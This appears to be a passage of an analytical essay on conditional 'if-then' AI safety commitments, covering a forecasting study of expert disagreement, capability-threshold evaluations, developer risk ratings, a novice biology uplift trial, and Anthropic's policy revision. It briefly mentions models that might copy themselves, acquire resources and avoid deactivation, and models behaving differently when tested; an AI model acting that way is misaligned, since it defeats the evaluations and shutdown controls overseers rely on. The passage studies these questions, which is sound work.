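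Late results and broken promises matter much more to the worried party than to the doubter. In the perfect-test example, the worried party does better to pay for safeguards now if the result would come so late that more than a fifth of the loss happens before the safeguards work. They also do better to pay now if they think there is more than a one in four chance that the developer will ignore the rule when X arrives. The doubter has almost nothing at stake and gains from signing even if the rule is unlikely to hold, so signing is weak evidence that they would keep it.

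The example assumes that each side can put a single number on its uncertainty. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk and that probability is not always the best tool for it. It uses the example of a die on which one face certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six, and only looking at the hidden faces can narrow that range. Someone with the same kind of uncertainty about X might put its probability anywhere between 1% and 50%. A positive result from the imperfect test would move that range to between 8% and 90%. Since 20% lies within the new range, they still would not know whether to pay for safeguards.

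### A search for evidence both sides would accept

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute set up an adversarial collaboration between people who were worried about AI and people who were not. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster had put it at 0.38%, and neither group had persuaded the other much. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked what future evidence would bring the two sides together.

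The study had 22 participants. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video, usually with a moderator, to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

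In this study, a crux was a question, usually one that would be answered by 2030, whose answer would change someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The researchers scored each crux by how much each possible answer would change a person's estimate, weighted by how likely that person thought the answer was, so a question about a shocking event that nobody expected would score low. From about 250 ideas, they chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and developed four questions for longer forecasts.

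The two groups' forecasts hardly changed. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were reacting to AI, at a time when GPT-4 had just been released. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well.

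The crux expected to produce the most agreement resembled a capability threshold. It asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median concerned participant put the chance at 25% and the median sceptic at 1%.

The researchers then calculated how the answer would change the disagreement in each of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In the pair they used as representative, the sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluators did not find the dangerous abilities, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. If they found them, the concerned participant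 would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic only to 0.22%, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. Weighting the two outcomes by the pair's combined estimate of their likelihood, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the gap to fall to 21.48 points, a reduction of about 1.2 points, or 5%. A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives a slightly smaller reduction of about one point.

For this pair, the test improves agreement only if it finds nothing. A result that would trigger the commitment makes them disagree more.

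The sceptics as a group would respond more strongly than that one person. Their median estimate would rise tenfold after a positive finding, from 0.1% to 1%. But one of them said the finding might mean little, because the abilities might be present "only barely", the question did not require an AI to harm anyone, and the news would probably lead people to strengthen their guardrails. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may picture different events when they consider the same positive finding. Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system resisting a powerful government, while someone who does not may imagine a result that meets the criteria on a technicality. The doubter in the invented example likewise refuses because they take most positive results for false alarms. Some concerned participants said a positive finding would reassure them a little, since it would show that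 the evaluations were working.

The two sides also disagreed about what the same future event would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate their method with two invented people, Alice and Bob, who put the chance of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both think extinction very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it does not. They differ only on whether the growth will happen, so finding out would remove almost all their disagreement. An if-then commitment needs people who, like Alice and Bob, agree on what the event would mean. But when the researchers asked real participants about world economic growth above 15% in any year before 2070, ten said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would be a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others took it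 as a warning.

The two sides also trusted different judges. Among questions with an answer by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would become much less worried if three of five named researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, halved their own estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered that question said it would not affect them at all. By contrast, nearly all participants agreed on which direction a positive finding on the METR question should move them. Across its quick and long versions, that question was the best source of agreement for 49 of the 121 pairs. An outside evaluator running a specified test may be the closest thing to a judge both sides will accept, though the METR question would reduce their disagreement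 by only 5%.

That figure is less damning than it looks. The questions had to resolve by 2030, while the catastrophe could come at any time up to 2100. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% also cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate above 1%, because today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the study, adds that if one question could close a large gap, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The researchers did not ask about several cruxes coming true together, which might move people much further. The 22 participants were also chosen because they disagreed, so they do not represent everyone with an opinion about AI.

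Newer work has not produced a clearly better crux. The study, a paper on "the limits of adversarial collaboration", appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, and *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, cites it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* covers the cruxes behind expert disagreement, and it discusses forecasts of intermediate milestones as part of building better forecasting infrastructure. Forecasts do seem to differ less for nearer events. In the pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, the forecasts of specialists and superforecasters were much closer on a sharp acceleration of AI progress than on catastrophe. That is mildly encouraging for rules triggered by near-term capabilities, although it does not show that the two groups would respond to a trigger in the same way.

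The study measured beliefs, but a conditional rule needs agreement only about what to do. Many sceptics thought even their own low estimates were alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. People who think this way could support strict safeguards without changing their forecasts, because the loss is so large compared with the cost. In the invented example, the loss is only five times the cost, so the doubter needs to be 20% sure. If it were a thousand times the cost, a 0.1% chance would be enough, and a doubter at 1% would want safeguards at once. The two would then agree on safeguards without a trigger. A trigger is most useful when safeguards are too expensive for the doubter to accept yet and the test is good enough to change the doubter's mind.

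## How to tell that a threshold has been crossed

A rule with a trigger takes effect only when someone concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. Evaluators can conclude that the model has the capability, that it lacks it, or that they cannot rule it out. People often confuse these conclusions, especially the claim that a model is dangerous and the much weaker claim that nobody has shown it to be safe.

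### Who wins when the tests are inconclusive

When tests for a dangerous capability are inconclusive, the burden of proof decides whether a developer must add safeguards. If a rule requires safeguards only once evaluators have shown that a model has the capability, the developer may release the model without them. If the rule requires safeguards unless the developer has shown that the model lacks the capability, the same test results oblige the developer to add them.

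A developer can also promise safeguards whenever it "cannot rule out" the capability. This wording, too, favors people who want safeguards, but taken literally it would cover almost every model, because no test fully excludes a dangerous ability. The promise needs a standard for how much doubt is enough, and whoever applies that standard controls the result. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* (May 2025) describes such a rule, under which the company must apply stricter safeguards if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below one. Anthropic's own staff decide what counts as sufficiently far. According to Bengio and colleagues, no established mechanism exists for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before they release a model.

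Evaluators can sometimes make a good case that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic gave an example in its system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's tests of the model. To test whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic assembled a set of scaled-down research tasks and committed in advance to a cut-off score of 0.6. It would treat a score below 0.6 as ruling the ability out, while a higher score would only lead to closer scrutiny. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355, and the researchers who tried it on their own work all agreed that it could not do the job. This is fairly strong evidence, but the score may understate the model's ability. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.440, and Anthropic suspected that part of the gap arose because it had tuned the prompts for the older model.

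Passing such a test does not show that a model has the ability. Another of Anthropic's tests asked the model to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate lines from a file. If no more than 20% of attempts succeeded, Anthropic would rule out a broader ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, about 33%. Anthropic then declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer help rule out the broader ability. It did not conclude that the model had that ability, and on a set of 42 harder software problems the model solved an average of 16.6, fewer than the required half.

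xAI and the coding company Magic leave less room for judgement. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare, both tie their thresholds to benchmark scores. Anyone who can run the benchmark can check whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the score may be a poor indicator of how dangerous the model is.

However a threshold is worded, it works only if someone runs the tests. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined eight AI companies for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. If a rule applies only after a positive finding, a developer that runs no tests never has to act. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, which weakens any finding that a model lacks an ability.

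### The ratings since May 2025

Bengio and colleagues list the cases from 2025 in which developers added safeguards because of a capability threshold. All of them concerned chemical and biological weapons. The table also includes the main ratings from 2026.

| Date | Model | Rating | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | AI Safety Level 3, weapons | Could not rule it out |
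| July and August 2025 | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking (OpenAI) | High, biology and chemistry | Precaution, without "definitive evidence" |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Early-warning alert, biology and chemistry | Model triggered the alert |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High, cyber | Precaution |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | CB-1, known chemical and biological weapons | "Treated" as having the ability |
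| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical, cyber | "Cannot rule out" in August, rated Critical in September |

Anthropic judged in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the stricter safeguards known as AI Safety Level 3, but it began preparing them for later models, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Its evidence on Claude Opus 4 included a small trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

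Bengio and colleagues describe the model's help as substantial. Experts who questioned the model reported "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process, but according to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, they also saw critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

Given this mixed evidence, Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed the stricter safeguards. It applied them anyway and said it might remove them if later tests placed the model below the threshold. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said it was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out". The company did rule out the next level up, which concerns help to experts rather than novices. A biosecurity expert spent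 two days asking the model to help with novel weapons and judged it unlikely to give experts much additional help, partly because it performed much like Claude Sonnet 3.7.

OpenAI's biology rating in July 2025 was also precautionary. Under its safety framework, a model is High if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, and then GPT-5 Thinking, as High and activated the corresponding safeguards for the first time. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already outperformed 94% of domain experts on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which was strong evidence of relevant knowledge, but OpenAI still did not consider the evidence definitive.

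Google DeepMind's framework has a buffer because its tests trigger an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the alert for chemical and biological risk. DeepMind could therefore say with confidence that the model had reached the alert level, without claiming that it had reached the dangerous level.

OpenAI treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity when it released the model in February 2026, again as a precaution. Cyber evidence differs from biological evidence because attackers already use AI systems in real operations, and developers report some of these cases. The reports are seldom enough to say with confidence how much the AI contributed. Bengio and colleagues add that outside testers have reportedly found greater cyber abilities in some models than the developers measured before release.

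OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the most serious rating so far. Its Critical level is for models that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached this level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level. But a developer that cannot rule a level out may decide to assign it, so an outsider cannot tell from the rating alone whether OpenAI had found positive evidence in the meantime.

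Anthropic's ratings are similarly ambiguous. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. It was firmer about automated AI research, saying the model had not crossed the threshold and was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

Whether a commitment has taken effect can depend on whether a model has an ability or is only being treated as having it. After the release of Claude Opus 4, a commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a forum post, asked how the company distinguished a model that had reached Level 3 from one that it treated as if it had. The commenter wondered whether this meant that Anthropic had technically not broken an earlier commitment. A commitment avoids this ambiguity if it takes effect when the developer assigns the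 level rather than when the model "reaches" it.

### The grey zone

Early supporters of if-then commitments imagined a single threshold. Before a model reached it, the developer could show that the risk was low, and once the model crossed it, the evidence would be strong enough to win support for government action. In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he had been mistaken to imagine such a threshold. He thought that he and METR had overestimated how much the world would learn about risk from capability evaluations, and how willing policymakers would be to assume that AI was dangerous until someone proved it safe.

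A model crosses one threshold when its developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, and a second when someone can persuade people who did not already believe it that the risk is high. Karnofsky expects models to stay in the grey zone between the two for a long time. His example was Claude Opus 4. More than nine months after activating the stricter safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite significant effort. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy, so his admission also helped to justify changes he wanted. But the ratings since May 2025 support his description of the evidence.

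The grey zone is wide partly because reassuring evidence disappears quickly while alarming evidence accumulates slowly. Much of the reassurance used to come from multiple-choice and similar automatically graded tests. By Ho and Berg's count, these made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations in 2025, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023, AI systems mostly scored below human experts on the public versions. By mid-2025 they had clearly passed the experts on most of them, and a test no longer provides reassurance once that happens.

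Outsiders can learn little from many of the remaining tests because companies publish few details. In its trial of weapons plans, for example, Anthropic counted a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group as a sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg pointed out that the internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%. This might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, since a grading rubric for weapons plans could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubted that this explained all the gaps.

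Written tests also barely address the sceptics' main objections. Many sceptics accept that a model can answer questions about viruses, but doubt that it can teach the manual skills people learn at a laboratory bench, or get a novice into a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. Studies of real weapons work would address these doubts better, but researchers who run or publish them risk violating national security laws and weapons treaties, as Bengio and colleagues explain. Researchers use harmless substitutes instead, and both sceptics and worriers can dispute how closely these match real weapons work.

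Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they also concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its safeguards, because the tests could not rule out the possibility.

In the grey zone, a careful developer takes on the burden of proving its model safe and, since it cannot, has to add safeguards. A government or a competitor usually waits for proof that the model is dangerous, which nobody can provide either. The developer therefore has to act on a finding that obliges nobody else to act. This can also distort the finding. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked more dangerous abilities, since its old policy would have required a pause if they had them, though he did not think the company had judged unreasonably. Still, the more a positive finding would require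 of a developer, the less weight its own negative findings deserve. Ho and Berg suggest that readers might place more trust in tests by outside bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

### A trial that both sides can cite

A randomised laboratory trial was the obvious way to narrow the grey zone, and the largest public one appeared in February 2026. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of the trial's funders. It had a representative on the advisory board and some input on aspects of the design, but no authority over the design.

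From late June to late August 2025, the participants attended 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants had to work out how to do each task and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. One of the models was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed under stricter safeguards the month before the trial began.

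Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues ran a further analysis, not part of their original plan, that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. They put the chance that AI helped at all at about 86%.

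An unworried reader can point out that the main result showed no benefit from the models, even with their filters off. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the one task on which the researchers could check. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and people in the AI group thought less of the models' help as the weeks passed. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish, overestimating both the novices and the benefit of AI. The real work would also be harder, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the tasks.

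A worried reader could reply that the trial was too small to detect a worrying effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. There were also signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group than in the internet group. Participants had only eight weeks and four hours of training in using AI, and they could not study the tasks at home. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker would face none of these limits. The models were also from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the results to estimate the worst case.

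The trial supports the unworried reader's view of the models it tested, because it gives good reason to doubt that they made novices several times as likely to succeed at this kind of work, which was one of the more alarming possibilities. It did not cover later models or more skilled users, and the worried reader has the better case on those.

Neither reader can use the trial to show that a model had crossed a threshold, partly because the thresholds are so vague. If a developer had set its threshold at a fivefold increase in a novice's chance of success, the trial would probably place mid-2025 models below it. If the threshold were a 1.5-fold increase, the trial would be inconclusive. It is also inconclusive for Karnofsky's tentative threshold of a 10% chance of success. Only four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, and a standard calculation puts the group's underlying success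 rate anywhere between about 2% and 13%. Karnofsky's imagined novice would also have six months instead of the trial's eight weeks, but would have to do the harder parts that the trial left out.

### The complaint that thresholds move

Some critics complain that an alarming ability stops counting as a trigger once a model acquires it. One of them proposes that developers apply if-then commitments retroactively, as though they had signed them years ago. In 2020 a cautious person might have asked for a pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. The critic argues that models have since done these things or come close, so developers should stop until safety researchers agree on remedies and the remedies are in place. Even a disputed or inconclusive finding would count as a trigger, because the critic thinks a system that looks potentially dangerous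 is enough to justify a pause.

One problem with the proposal is hindsight. Nobody signed these commitments, and someone writing them today can choose conditions that models have already met and omit those that would now look foolish.

The main reply is that the early thresholds were badly drawn, and the laboratory trial offers some support for this. Suppose someone in 2020 had asked for a pause once a model outperformed virologists at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 would have met that condition in 2025. But o3 was among the models available to the novices in the trial, and the group with AI was no more likely to complete the central tasks than the group without it. The threshold would have looked sensible in advance, yet it would have halted development over an ability that gave novices much less practical help than expected from its test score. Karnofsky makes the related argument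 that a rigid promise can commit a company to burdensome measures that do little for safety if the company fails to anticipate the future well.

Anthropic had allowed for this possibility when it left some abilities without thresholds. In an earlier policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it noted that by the time a model had one of these abilities, there might be evidence that stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same ability.

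It is too convenient for a developer that missed its own threshold to reply that the threshold was mistaken. Outsiders can check whether the developer said beforehand what a result would mean, and whether it replaced the old test with one at least as demanding. Anthropic's handling of the file-cleaning test looks reasonable by this standard. It dropped the test after the model passed, but it had only ever used the test to rule an ability out, and it kept the harder software problems. Its treatment of cyberattacks looks worse, because it dropped that category without ever setting a threshold, so nobody could say which result would have obliged it to act.

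## Whether developers keep their commitments when a threshold is near

A developer that makes an if-then commitment gets most of the benefit before it has to give much up. Publishing the commitment earns it credit with regulators, job applicants and people worried about AI, while the dangerous capability and the delay it would require may still look remote. By the time a model comes close to the threshold, the developer has spent heavily on it and competitors are about to release their own, so keeping the commitment has become expensive.

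Invented numbers can illustrate this credibility problem. Suppose a delay would cost a company 100 units, and the company thinks it has a 5% chance of having to delay. The promise then has an expected cost of 5 units, so a reputational gain worth 10 is reason enough to sign. Once the threshold is reached, delaying costs 100. If breaking the promise costs only 30, the company does better to break it, even if it signed in good faith.

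A contract dispute can go to court, where a judge with no stake in the outcome decides whether the condition holds and can make a breach expensive. With a voluntary safety framework, the company that would bear the cost of a delay decides whether its model has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, and it can also rewrite the framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, made the final decision on safeguards. They also proposed changes to the policy, which the board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also received the company's safety reports.

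### What Anthropic had promised

In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic called its policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. If a model needed stricter safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

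The commitment became much more demanding at higher thresholds. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI development, Anthropic required security that would stop state-backed thieves. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders thought models had a reasonable probability of crossing such thresholds within about two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

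In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier, 2023 version of this exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe.

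Anthropic had also loosened other parts of its policy, according to its own changelog. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold buffer between its tests and the dangerous level, saying the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below.

Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it applied its Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. That argument is reasonable, but the change is also what one would expect given the credibility problem, because Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it was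 about to apply.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The duty to pause and the strictest security requirements are now among the industry-wide recommendations.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
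|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights, and a pause in training | No general duty to delay |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the industry |
| AI research thresholds | Full automation of an entry-level researcher, then dramatic acceleration of AI development | Two years of 2018–2024 AI progress compressed into one |
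| Public assessment of risk | Summaries of capability and safeguards reports when a model is deployed | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of goals, "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic would still delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines by the compression of research in the table. The first is when it has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good. It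 concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

The change shifts the burden of proof. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to stop unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate or that a competitor's conduct justified lowering them, whereas version 3.0 lets it continue unless it has good evidence about its competitors. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline, from strong safeguards that Anthropic might lower to weaker ones that it might raise.

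In exchange, Anthropic must state in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only when the report covers a highly capable model and the company has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. It has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

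### The reasons for the change

Anthropic justified the new policy mainly by pointing to its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Government action on AI safety had been slow. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the required safeguards alone, since RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this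 would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Karnofsky put more weight on the pressure he had felt under the old policy to conclude that models had not reached the higher thresholds. He argued that a Risk Report is easier to write honestly when its conclusions don't trigger anything.

He also thought a pause by one company would fail as a warning. While the evidence was still ambiguous, outsiders would see the pause as a false alarm, and some competitors would see a chance to overtake. He rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties both do better if both hold back, because he thought at least some companies would not hold back even if Anthropic did.

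Some critics asked why Anthropic had not kept the old policy and invoked the escape clause if necessary. Karnofsky replied that staff would have had to work towards two incompatible plans, and that a last-minute change would have looked worse than one made in advance. He expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that companies drop such promises when they become inconvenient.

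His account of the pressure on Anthropic's findings is persuasive, partly because it doesn't flatter the company. But the pressure came both from the heavy burden a positive finding imposed on Anthropic and from the company making the finding itself. Anthropic removed most of the burden and kept making the findings. It could instead have tried to keep the burden and have someone else make the findings.

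Karnofsky gives several reasons for moving slowly on outside review. Almost nobody has experience of it, and an unfair judgement could do damage, and Anthropic would struggle to rebut it publicly because the evidence would be confidential. Independent reviewers are hard to find because many Anthropic employees have friends in the small AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviews. Government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company. These are good reasons not to promise full outside review at once, but they don't justify dropping the duty to pause. The case for dropping it depends on his other claim, that Anthropic should not commit in advance to pausing alone even if the finding is correct.

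### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky counts protection against misuse as a partial success of the old policy. Anthropic had promised that any model that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons would be very hard to jailbreak for that purpose. Its researchers built classifiers that filter users' requests and the model's answers. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very like the policy.

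Engineers also had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the filters had blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and persuaded the companies that sell access to Anthropic's models to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, or their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a shared goal that the leadership had publicly endorsed, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved.

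The account of the safeguards that Anthropic published in 2025 had a similar effect. When someone proposed weakening a filter, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic and from Karnofsky, who advised it on the policy, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without the policy. Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal was worth all the effort put into it.

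He thinks the results on security were more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to invest more in protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data can leave its systems. But he worries that it drew attention away from less glamorous improvements that would have helped against many threats. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it covered theft by technically skilled employees with authorised access, and he considers protecting against that unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company probably meets even without the data limits.

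Karnofsky concludes that public targets work when they are ambitious but achievable. The misuse filters were both, but security against states was out of reach, and the staff preparing for it worked with less urgency and focus than in the earlier effort. This seems right, but a company can also meet an achievable target without giving up much. Anthropic says it put the Level 3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost to the company, so that success shows that the policy could get Anthropic to do extra work, not that the company would have accepted a long delay.

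### The charge of a broken promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on. He thought this made it harder to trust the company and harder for laboratories and governments to coordinate. He thanked Anthropic for admitting the change openly, and thought it was better to abandon the commitments now than to break them quietly later.

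Much of his evidence concerns how Anthropic's staff had described the policy. He quotes an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold them to their commitments even if they were later tempted to break them.

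Habryka's count is one critic's recollection, but the exchange with Hubinger is in writing. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. He says he always saw the policy as a first version, and that a voluntary pause was never one of his main aims for such policies.

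Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept its word. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company should still be held accountable for a promise it should not have made. Mowshowitz wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. They object that the company benefited from the promise, for example through easier recruitment and less criticism, and then withdrew it before keeping it required much sacrifice.

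The text of version 2.2 partly supports them. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it followed its own procedure for doing so. But it had also said when it might lower its safeguards, and in February 2026 it did not claim that this situation had arisen. It used its general power to amend instead, which had no such condition. Karnofsky says he began to push for the change in February 2025. Anthropic published two more versions after that, in March and May 2025, and the May version still began by calling the policy a public commitment.

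Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. The third option, which they preferred, was to drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something else.

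They especially valued the Risk Reports because no other leading developer explained in a structured way why it had decided to go ahead, or covered models it used only internally. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. It had added a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it could do so at similar cost.

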